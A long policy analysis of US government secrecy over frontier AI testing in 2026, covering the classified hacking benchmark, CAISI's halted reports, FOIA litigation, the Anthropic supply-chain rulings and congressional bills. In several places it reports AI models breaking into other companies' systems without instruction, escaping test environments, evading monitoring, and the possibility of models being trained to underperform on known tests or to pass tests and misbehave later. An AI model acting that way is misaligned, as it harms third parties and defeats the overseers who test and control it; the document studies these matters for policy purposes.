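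It is also uncertain how much the silence achieved. German scientists did misjudge graphite, but some historians think the cost of purifying it mattered more than this mistake in the German army's choice of heavy water. The silence also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped printing work on fission and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

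The government tested the born-secret idea in court in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a small magazine in Wisconsin, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants. The Energy Department said the article contained restricted data, and in March Judge Robert Warren barred the magazine from printing it. Warren accepted that a mistaken ban would damage free speech, but he reasoned that wrongly allowing the article could contribute to a nuclear war.

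The case ended within six months. A researcher found weapon reports with similar information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library, where officials had put them by mistake. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Chuck Hansen, an amateur historian of the bomb, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, and the magazine published the article. No appeals court ruled on whether Congress can make a private citizen's ideas secret from birth, so anyone who proposes a similar law for AI can cite only one judge's temporary order.

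Secrecy also limited the magazine's ability to defend itself in the case. The government filed part of its evidence under seal. The magazine's lawyers got security clearances and could read it, but they weren't allowed to discuss it with the editors they represented.

In the early 1980s the Reagan administration worried that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American universities. In 1982 the Pentagon objected to so many papers at an engineering conference in San Diego that their authors withdrew about a hundred. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that universities accounted for little of the leakage. In September 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), under which the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If the government needs to control federally funded research at a university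 or laboratory, it has to classify that research instead of relying on vaguer pressure.

NSDD-189 settled the matter for most university science, and later administrations reaffirmed it, but it gives AI researchers limited protection. The directive defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, and it expressly excludes proprietary research and industrial development. In 1985, most published physics and cryptography research of military interest came from universities. The research that matters most for frontier models now takes place in companies that don't publish it, so the directive has little openness to protect. It is also only a presidential policy, which another president can replace.

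### What the government withheld in 2026

The hacking benchmark is the clearest case of secrecy, because Executive Order 14409 requires a classified process for testing models and setting the threshold for a covered frontier model. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this classified process with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for classifying AI systems are public.

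The comparison is a little unfair. The best-known European threshold for general-purpose models is 10²⁵ floating-point operations used in training, and knowing that number doesn't help a criminal. A threshold based on hacking skill has to refer to particular tasks, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and publishing those tasks could do some harm.

CAISI, by contrast, used to publish some of its reports. Around 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the story, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing results with other agencies. According to the Journal's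 sources, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so the pause may owe as much to a dispute over who should do the work as to any fear of what the reports would reveal.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to Edwards. The total came without a breakdown, so the number published is unknown. The published ones include a September 2025 comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones. In late 2024 the centre, under its earlier name, also published joint tests with its British counterpart of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. These examples suggest, but don't prove, that most of the 40 were never published. The June instruction therefore ended a modest practice of publishing at a centre that had never released its full record.

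The pause was supposed to last while the government implemented the order, and the main deadline for that was 1 August. Congress began asking in August why the centre wasn't publishing. The centre still wasn't publishing in November, ABC News reported.

For a while, the testing framework had no clear legal status. On 3 August the White House said the framework was finished but would not describe its contents. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. According to the article, the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, but the framework was an unclassified document that officials had chosen not to release. CBS News (2026) found it still unreleased on 10 September.

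The nonprofit Protect Democracy had requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. The White House science policy office first sent it 132 heavily redacted pages. According to the AI critic Gary Marcus, they revealed little except the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces some of the pages. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found in response to a narrower request, a refusal also reported in The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. As of early November, the government had not released the framework, the benchmark or the threshold.

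The refusal came with an index that describes each record without revealing it, and the index is informative. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) sets out what it lists:

- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July.
- On the legal authority for the framework, the government cites only a draft of the executive order dated 24 May, which it withholds as privileged advice.
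- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners that could use a covered model before its release.

The earliest of those messages dates from 25 June, more than five weeks before the framework was finished. The limited releases of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 began on 26 June. The messages may well concern those releases, although the index doesn't name the companies. If so, officials were approving lists of customers before they had finished writing the rules for it.

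The government's reasons for withholding the framework are hard to reconcile with what the White House said in August. One reason is the act's national security exemption, which covers only information officials have properly classified. Perhaps officials classified the framework later. Under the 2009 order, they can classify a document after someone has asked for it, but only if a senior official takes personal responsibility for that document. Or perhaps only a few sentences about the threshold are classified. Then the law would normally require the government to release the rest, but the government said in its letter that it can't reasonably separate any part.

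The government also relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information that companies share with officials about cyber threats. The act might cover a company's report of a software flaw, but it seems less likely to cover rules that officials wrote themselves.

### The case for secrecy and its costs

A test of hacking ability can be dangerous to publish. To find out whether a model can break into a computer, examiners give it a realistic target and see how far it gets. If the target contains a real flaw that nobody has repaired, publishing the test would show attackers how to exploit it. Criminals would learn from detailed results which model to steal or trick into helping them, and foreign governments would learn which of their methods the Americans know about.

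Publishing a test can also ruin it. Developers train models on vast amounts of internet text, so a published test tends to end up in the training data, and the model then scores well on problems it has already seen. A company that wants to avoid government attention could also train its model to fail the known tasks while leaving its real abilities intact, or stop just below a known threshold.

But teachers do publish the syllabus, the pass mark and the procedure for appeals. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, launched a testing platform that uses exclusive data to grade models (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). A government can announce a test and what it measures while keeping the questions secret. The arguments about attackers and training data justify hiding the questions, and perhaps the threshold. They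 do little to explain why the government withheld a seven-page framework, or why CAISI stopped publishing altogether, including its findings on models already on sale.

Secrecy keeps outside researchers from checking the government's work. In the Fable 5 dispute, Commerce blocked the model three days after the Journal reported that CAISI had stopped publishing. A public summary could have shown outsiders whether CAISI's results supported the directive, as Kessler implied, or Anthropic's account of its safeguards.

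Secrecy also makes mistakes last longer, as it may have done with the German error about graphite. If the NSA's test overstates what a model can do because the examiners used an unrealistically weak target, few people could notice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, told Marcus that secrecy invites corruption and "mistakes that could be avoided with greater transparency".

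A defender could answer that the NSA's own hackers are well qualified to catch errors. But a secret benchmark also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the agency's interest in exploiting software flaws has influenced its decisions.

Smaller companies have another complaint. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that only the big companies have read the rules, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can plan a release around requirements that a start-up has to guess at. They also had a chance to comment on the draft, so the rules may suit them.

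The damage to open-source developers is probably smaller than Stan's argument suggests, because the White House has said the programme won't cover open-weight models. A young company with a closed model is worse off, as are businesses that want to become trusted partners, such as a security firm whose competitor already has early access to a powerful model. Such businesses can't prepare an application without knowing what officials look for. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that more than two dozen organisations from both political camps asked the White House to publish the framework, so the complaint doesn't come only from the administration's opponents.

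### What needs hiding

| Information | Harm from publishing it | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and working attack code | Attackers can use them and developers can train on them | Secret while the test is in use |
| Detailed results for a model | Points attackers to flaws that nobody has repaired | Publish after repairs, with a short summary earlier |
| The exact threshold | Developers could aim just below it | Secret, but open to outside experts with clearances |
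| Names of trusted partners | Exposes them to theft and reveals companies' customers | Publish later |
| Criteria for choosing partners | Little | Publish |
| Deadlines and steps for submitting a model | Little | Publish |
| Legal basis and appeal rights | Little | Publish |

Much of the sensitive material becomes harmless with time. Security researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the maker first and publish the details later. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw. CAISI could likewise publish its results once the affected companies have had time to act. A permanent or open-ended halt to publication needs a stronger justification than a delay does, and the government has offered none in public.

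Whether to keep the threshold secret is a closer call. If the government published a precise number, a developer could design a model to score just under it. But developers can ask the government whether a model is covered, so a company that asks about several versions will learn roughly where the threshold is. The largest companies will submit the most models and learn the most, which adds to their advantage over newcomers.

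The Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the atomic bomb project helped to found in 1945, proposes a compromise for the benchmark. The Defense Department would appoint research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute to check the government's evaluation standards. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers, and their staff already work in secure facilities. Officials would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

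These centres would be independent of the companies, but much less so of the government, because the Defense Department pays for them and the NSA is part of that department. They could catch technical errors, such as an unrealistic target, but they seem less likely to publicly accuse the NSA of misusing the benchmark. Somebody outside the department, such as a court or the staff of a congressional committee, would therefore need access too.

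Almost nothing about an appeal procedure needs to be secret. A company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model has to know where to complain, how soon it will get an answer and who will decide, none of which reveals the test questions. If the complaint depends on classified evidence, a lawyer or judge with a clearance can examine it, as in the *Progressive* case. The magazine's editors found that arrangement frustrating, but they did have a judge to hear their case. Executive Order 14409 provides for no appeal. If the framework contains an appeal procedure, some of the companies it was written for can't use it because they have never seen the framework.

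Protect Democracy objects most strongly to the secrecy of the legal basis. Allen (2026), writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, says the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them, without having said what law allows this. The administration could reply that a voluntary programme needs very little legal authority, but it could say so publicly without helping hackers.

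### Can the government classify AI research?

So far the secrecy concerns the government's own tests, reports and rules. Some people who worry about superintelligence also want to restrict research itself. Mark and Scher, who work at two organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, examine a law that would let officials classify AI research wherever it takes place. Publishing a classified discovery would then have consequences like those for publishing other secrets. They think the idea is sound policy but expect it to conflict seriously with the First Amendment's protection of speech.

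American courts presume that prior restraint, which means stopping people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards, is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a history of the Vietnam War, even though the government had classified them. As Mark and Scher summarise the test, the government has to show that publication poses a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat.

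The government can classify the NSA's own benchmark without running into this problem, because nobody has a constitutional right to read government files. A university researcher who discovers a better way to train models has a much stronger claim to constitutional protection. Mark and Scher think courts would also protect company research, though perhaps less fully, as commercial speech.

The government would find the test very hard to meet for most AI research. A method that makes training twice as efficient might bring superintelligence closer, and superintelligence might be a disaster, but the disaster would require many further steps by many other people. The government's case would also depend on a prediction that experts dispute. It would have a better case against a paper containing working code to shut down a power grid, because the harm could follow within hours of publication.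 Even the ban on the hydrogen bomb article, whose subject could plainly kill millions, lasted only six months and ended before an appeals court had ruled on it.

The law on software is less settled. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. He argued that this was a prior restraint, because he was using the code to explain his ideas to other researchers. A district court agreed in 1996, and so did an appeals panel in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the case set no binding precedent. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms, which people can read and discuss, but not model weights, which mainly control what a computer does.

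If they are right, the government has more freedom to restrict the release of a model than to restrict a paper about how to build one. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licensing system for releases with proper procedural safeguards, though they think Congress would have to pass a law to create it. In older cases about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. A secret framework without a known appeal procedure would be hard to defend by that standard if the government ever made it compulsory.

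Mark and Scher offer the Atomic Energy Act as the best precedent for classifying research. They compare chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science, and note that there are no well-publicised reports of a terrorist group with a nuclear weapon. They admit that any success of nuclear secrecy may be indirect. The difficulty of making enriched uranium or plutonium has probably done more to keep nuclear weapons from terrorists than the secrecy of weapon designs, since outsiders had worked out much about those designs by 1979. Chips could be the equivalent obstacle for AI, in which case controlling them would do more good than classifying papers and raise fewer questions about free speech.

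The analogy is weakest on who holds the knowledge. In 1946 most of what Congress wanted to protect came from a government project whose staff had already accepted secrecy. Knowledge about AI is spread across companies and universities in many countries, and an American law would not bind a laboratory in Beijing or London. Foreign scientists would also notice, as Flyorov did, if American researchers suddenly stopped publishing on a topic.

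The government may never have to win such a case. The First Amendment protects people who want to publish, and the leading companies mostly don't want to publish their best methods. Their employees sign confidentiality agreements, and the companies have commercial reasons to enforce them. Officials who want a discovery kept secret can ask a company that already wants the same thing. Asking requires no law and produces no order that a court could review.

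## Whether public oversight weakens

Government supervision of AI companies can grow while public oversight shrinks. Officials supervise a company when they test its model or delay a release. Public oversight is the ability of legislators, courts, journalists, outside researchers and citizens to see and contest decisions, including those officials' decisions. In 2026 the US government gained a classified test, early access to new models and a say in who could use them first. An NSA examiner who finds a dangerous flaw and gets it fixed has made people safer, but nobody outside can tell whether the examiner missed other flaws or went easier on one company than on its rival.

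### How much the public could see before

The public had little federal oversight of frontier AI to lose. Before 2026 developers chose whether to let CAISI test their models and, for the most part, what to publish about their own tests. Dario Amodei had urged Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risks, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Legislators were still working on disclosure requirements in April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) describes a new bipartisan bill that would make the largest developers disclose how they train their models. California had gone further than Congress in September 2025, when its governor signed a law requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents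 to the state.

Public oversight was weak to begin with, and the gap between what officials know and what everybody else knows has widened mainly because officials know more. Most of the new secrecy covers new powers. The testing framework, for example, didn't exist until the summer of 2026, so the public didn't lose access to it. The government did stop CAISI's reports, which were few but let outsiders compare a company's own assessment with the government's.

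### What Congress asked for

Members of Congress have followed the testing programme mostly by writing letters. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote on 26 June to Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, White House officials who were helping to manage CAISI. According to Budd's summary of Executive Order 14409, the NSA director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Budd mentioned no report to Congress. A separate law requires the president to keep the intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities, but it is unclear whether testing a company's product counts as one.

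Senator Budd, a Republican, responded to the halt in CAISI's reports by asking the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and supported its new role. He argued that open findings help American researchers and warn businesses off unsafe Chinese models, citing CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek from September 2025 and May 2026. Budd accepted that AI was a security matter and used the rivalry with China to argue for openness.

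On 3 August, five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly, asked the administration in a letter to explain its "current policy and approach to limiting access to advanced AI models", according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). Gillibrand and Warner both sit on the Intelligence Committee, so even senators with access to classified briefings thought they had to ask in public, though they may have known more than they let on. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the White House met AI companies the next day to discuss the finished framework.

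The five Democrats also appealed to national security, saying they wanted a "clear public framework" to protect the country and preserve its lead in AI (Senator Warner's office, 2026). MeriTalk quotes them saying that a rigorous process for evaluating frontier models "requires a statutory framework".

Some members of Congress wanted more supervision instead of more openness. On 5 August Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about models that companies had not yet released. An OpenAI model had, without human instruction, entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed intrusions by its own models. His office's *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026) describes his aim as giving the government better "visibility" into such models. The administration could grant all his requests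 without disclosing anything to the public.

More letters followed in October. Two Democratic senators asked how far the industry had influenced the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). A week later Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Jay Clayton and Kratsios about models that had escaped their test environments or evaded monitoring. They asked for more funding for CAISI, more testing by government laboratories and "qualified third-party testing" alongside it (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*).

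These letters had not produced CAISI's reports or the framework by early November. Officials have no legal duty to give a useful answer to a senator's letter. A committee can subpoena documents, but that normally takes the support of its chair or a majority, and Republicans controlled both chambers in 2026. Party loyalty may therefore explain as much of Congress's weakness as deference on national security does. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, had already complained in June that Congress was "missing in action" (Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026)).

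Hearings worked better. Jeffrey Kessler made his remark about the export office's "tools" in answer to a congressman's direct question, and it is still among the best public evidence of how the government sees the programme.

### The bills

In July, members of both parties introduced bills that would give federal oversight of frontier AI a basis in law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the FRONTIER Act with two more sponsors from each party. Obernolte's office describes it as a national, risk-based framework (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). It would require large developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. In September the bill was still before the House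 Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)).

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow them down or shut them off. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, could order them to do so if a system could cause catastrophic harm (Representative Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Companies would also have to report incidents (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026).

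The FRONTIER Act would do more for public oversight. Independent auditors don't answer to the government, and outsiders can check a transparency report if they can read it. A shutdown power mainly adds to government supervision. If officials could use it without publishing their reasons, it would resemble the June directive against Anthropic with a better legal basis. Incident reports would help the public only if people outside the department could see them.

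Senator Warner also introduced a bill to set up testing before release and a voluntary system for reporting incidents, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). In September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

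### The courts and the supply-chain designation

Unlike a senator's letter, a court ruling can overturn a decision. In Anthropic's case, the judges disagreed with one another. The Pentagon had restricted the company under two separate legal designations, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

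On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for keeping its limits on military use of its Claude models. She also called the decision by Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth "arbitrary and capricious", according to Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026). She pointed to his February announcement barring military contractors from any commercial business with Anthropic, a ban that went well beyond the Pentagon's own purchases.

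The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) applies a 2018 law that lets agencies exclude risky technology suppliers. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that a person may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or spy on it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found ample support for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed such a risk. Anthropic's restrictions had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users more than once, and a dispute over an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as intended.

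Katsas rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims as well. He thought the Pentagon had excluded the company because it refused an essential contract term, not because it supported more regulation of AI. The law normally gives a supplier notice and a chance to respond before an agency excludes it, but an agency head can postpone both by citing an urgent national-security interest. Anthropic got to respond after it was excluded, and the majority thought that was fair.

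The postponement is the part that most resembles securitization. Congress wrote a faster procedure for emergencies into an ordinary procurement law, and a court let the Pentagon use it against Anthropic.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, while Congress's words suggest a different kind of threat. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) of uncertainty for contractors.

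The petition was apparently still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it because that court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but they show that the September ruling may not last.

Fifteen friend-of-the-court briefs in the case supported Anthropic and one supported the government. Anthropic's supporters included retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, civil-liberties groups, conservative organisations, and employees of OpenAI and Google. The case also gave the public a detailed official account of a dispute over military AI that the two sides could otherwise have settled in private.

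But a court can rule only if someone brings a case. No judge ruled on the June export controls before Commerce lifted them, and OpenAI had no order to challenge. A company that needs the same officials to treat its next model favorably has a good reason not to sue.

### The fight over the records

People with no dispute of their own with the government can still request its documents. Protect Democracy filed its request for the testing framework on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It asked for a quick court order and submitted supporting statements from several people, including a state senator (Allen). The nonprofit called the programme a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

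The two sides reached an agreement in September, and on the 15th Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record: the framework, the names of the trusted partners, the legal basis, and the terms on which companies take part in GOLD EAGLE. GOLD EAGLE is apparently the clearinghouse through which developers and operators of critical infrastructure share information about software flaws. The government refused the request in October despite the agreement, The Information reported. If the government had agreed only to search for and process the records, it kept its word, but Protect Democracy gained very little by narrowing its request.

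The public still learned from the list of withheld records that officials were clearing trusted partners until at least 17 September, so the system was operating for weeks after the framework was finished. Bot Mutiny points out that no document on the list sets out the GOLD EAGLE terms; officials either never wrote any down or did not find them.

A judge can read withheld documents in private and order the government to release them. But judges usually give considerable weight to officials' claims about national security, and Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on these claims by early November.

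*Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, by Adam Marshall for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a law that barely works for anyone, so the refusal might have little to do with AI. The backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 financial year, and the Education Department took an average of 171 days to deal with a simple one. But neglect doesn't explain Protect Democracy's case. The group received a final refusal 84 days after its request, with national security among the main grounds. The lawsuit no doubt sped up the response, but officials still read the documents and decided to withhold them from the public.

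Journalists face similar resistance. The War Horse, a nonprofit news organisation, has sued the Pentagon for records of how senior military officials use generative AI (Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026)).

### What came out anyway

Most public knowledge of the government's actions came from companies and officials who chose to disclose them. Anthropic announced the June directive, and OpenAI announced the request to limit GPT-5.6. Current and former officials told newspapers about the halt to CAISI's reports and the White House's growing control over the centre. The Center for American Progress based its argument about licensing largely on company statements and press reports.

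The OpenAI intrusion came to light in a similar way. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its own models had done it, and that it had "intentionally not enabled" some safeguards during the evaluation. Hugging Face published a technical timeline six days later. According to Tech Policy Press, Reuters then found that the agent had also compromised a client of Modal, another technology company. The Kill Switch bill appeared two days after OpenAI's admission, and Banks sent his letter two weeks after that. No government tester was involved in these disclosures, which quickly led to political argument.

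The episode also shows that public disclosure depends heavily on luck. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and was willing to disclose it. A bank or a power company might have kept quiet, and a trusted partner that had promised confidentiality might have had to.

Outside researchers can test a model once it is on sale and compare their results with the developer's. But unless their organisation is a trusted partner, they can't examine a covered model while officials are deciding who gets it.

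### Comparing the result with the theory

A simple reading of the Copenhagen School predicts that when officials treat AI as a matter of survival, the public will learn less and fewer people will be able to object. The government did disclose less about its testing in 2026, but people still objected in Congress, in court and in September's coalition letter, whose signatories told the president that the framework "must be public" (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). Apart from Anthropic's victory before Judge Lin, these objections have mostly failed to change what the government does.

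One explanation is that AI is only partly securitized. Budd, Warner and Rounds all accept that frontier models are a national-security problem, but they reject, to varying degrees, the idea that the executive branch should therefore handle it alone. Legislators who ask for a statute, audits and published research agree that there is a danger but do not think it requires bypassing ordinary procedures.

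The administration may also have persuaded one audience and failed with another. This explanation fits the courts fairly well, since the Pentagon had to justify its designations to judges and won only one of the two cases. But the two courts applied different laws, and neither had to decide whether the nation's survival was at stake. The explanation fits Congress and the public less well, because the administration kept both the June directive and the framework confidential and so hardly tried to persuade them.

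Or the theory may overstate how much securitization weakens oversight. Wæver had one-party states in mind, but American senators, judges and newspapers don't lose their powers when an official mentions national security. If researchers call every case with loud opposition "incomplete" securitization, no evidence can count against the theory.

Partial securitization fits 2026 best, because critics often agree with the administration about the danger and disagree about who should decide. But the year is a weak test of the theory's prediction, because Congress never voted for emergency powers over AI. If it did, and hearings, lawsuits and leaks still changed decisions afterwards, the theory would have overstated how much oversight weakens. If they stopped, or continued without effect, the theory would look much stronger.

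The Paris School explains these events more easily. Bigo and his colleagues would expect the knowledge needed for a good argument to move to security professionals while everyone else kept arguing, which is roughly what happened in 2026. But this reading does not explain why the administration published the executive order but kept secret the seven-page framework that the order called for.

### Signs of lasting weakening

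Six months of secrecy could result from the confusion of starting any new programme. These developments would help distinguish a temporary loss of oversight from a lasting one.

| What to watch | Lasting weakening | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's evaluations | No reports, even on models already on sale | Regular reports, perhaps after a delay for repairs |
| The testing framework | A judge accepts that all of it can stay secret | Officials or a court release most of it |
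| The supply-chain ruling | It stands, and agencies use the urgent procedure in other contract disputes | The full appeals court narrows or reverses it |
| Legislation | New powers over models without published reasons or review | Criteria and reporting duties in law |
| Accidents and intrusions | Companies tell only the government | Companies and victims keep publishing |

If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before January, that would be weak evidence about whether public oversight is weakening, since most bills fail. A change in how companies report accidents would be more serious and harder to notice. In July the public learned of an intrusion because a victim published what it knew. If Congress requires incident reports but keeps them confidential, or if companies come to treat a private report to officials as enough, the government could learn about every such intrusion while the public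 hears of fewer. Legislators from both parties could vote for confidential reporting in an open debate, without anyone declaring an emergency.

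## What AI safety advocates sought, what they got and what they caused

Some AI safety advocates adopted the language of national security because they expected other arguments to fail. Between Donald Trump's election in November 2024 and his return to office, a group of researchers posted *Aligning AI Safety Projects with a Republican Administration* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many advocates discuss strategy. They expected security interests to dominate any federal regulation of AI for the next four years, and they doubted that the new administration would restrict companies for safety's sake or sign a treaty without an immediate benefit to the United States. They therefore recommended "leaning into" the goals that advocates and security officials shared.

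### The tactical case

AI safety advocates saw several goals they shared with national-security officials. Officials who tracked advanced chips to stop smuggling to China would also learn to supervise the hardware that any dangerous AI system needs. Better security at AI companies would protect American intellectual property. Both groups also had reason to stop AI from helping people build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

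Security officials also had money and political protection. The researchers thought the Defense Department might become "a key ally to AI safety initiatives" once the danger looked credible. The department had a much larger budget than the Commerce Department, and Republicans were less likely to cut its funding. Export controls on chips already had support in both parties. This view gained some support in October 2026, when senators from both parties proposed new reporting requirements for the Pentagon's large AI contractors (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

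The researchers also wrote that new projects should at least not press for anything that explicitly conflicted with American security or economic interests. They listed PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, among the efforts unlikely to succeed. Following this advice would have been a large concession, since advocates would have stopped asking for what many in the movement wanted most.

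People outside the movement made similar arguments. The think tank CNAS (2025) warned that a handful of companies held most of the technical expertise in advanced AI, and that voluntary information-sharing would probably prove insufficient as companies had more to lose from transparency. In The Cipher Brief, Covino and Delaney wanted the government to learn about companies' internal models, including models the companies never meant to release. Otherwise, they warned, Chinese hackers might know more about American AI than American officials did. They also feared that a spy could tamper with a model so that it passed its tests and misbehaved later. Safety researchers worry that models could do this even without tampering, so better tests could help with both problems.

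After Mythos, the argument became easier to make. Mahmood (2026) wrote that "these product releases are now national security events" in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the America First Policy Institute, which former Trump officials founded. He told readers not to fixate on hacking, because AI would also matter for science and weapons research.

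Other advocates thought the tactic was a mistake. The physicist Max Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he called the strategy of beating China to advanced AI fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. His criticism fits Futerman's warning that a government focused on its rival will race.

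Even protecting model weights might encourage racing. Winning a race is worth little if the loser can steal the winner's model, so better security makes winning more valuable. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* sets out this possibility without claiming that it is likely or that it outweighs the benefits of security. Those benefits could be large. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security team said the companies were not yet ready to protect their models, though he thought they could be.

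### Demands and results

| Demand | What the government had done by November 2026 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Secure model weights | Offered help to willing companies | A required standard |
| Testing before release | Set up voluntary early access and a classified hacking test | A duty to take part, and tests of other dangers in the order |
| Expert staff in government | Ordered more hiring of cybersecurity specialists | A well-funded, stable testing centre |
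| Slower or conditional release | Held back three models for a few weeks | Published criteria, and any limit on development |

Advocates won no binding rule on the security of model weights, though fear of Chinese theft should have made this their easiest demand. The opening section of Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, includes a promise to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but later sections set no security standard for companies' weights. The closest provision requires protection, including from insiders, for models that developers lend to the government. Outside the order, officials had declined to enforce President Biden's export rule on weights and offered help only to willing companies.

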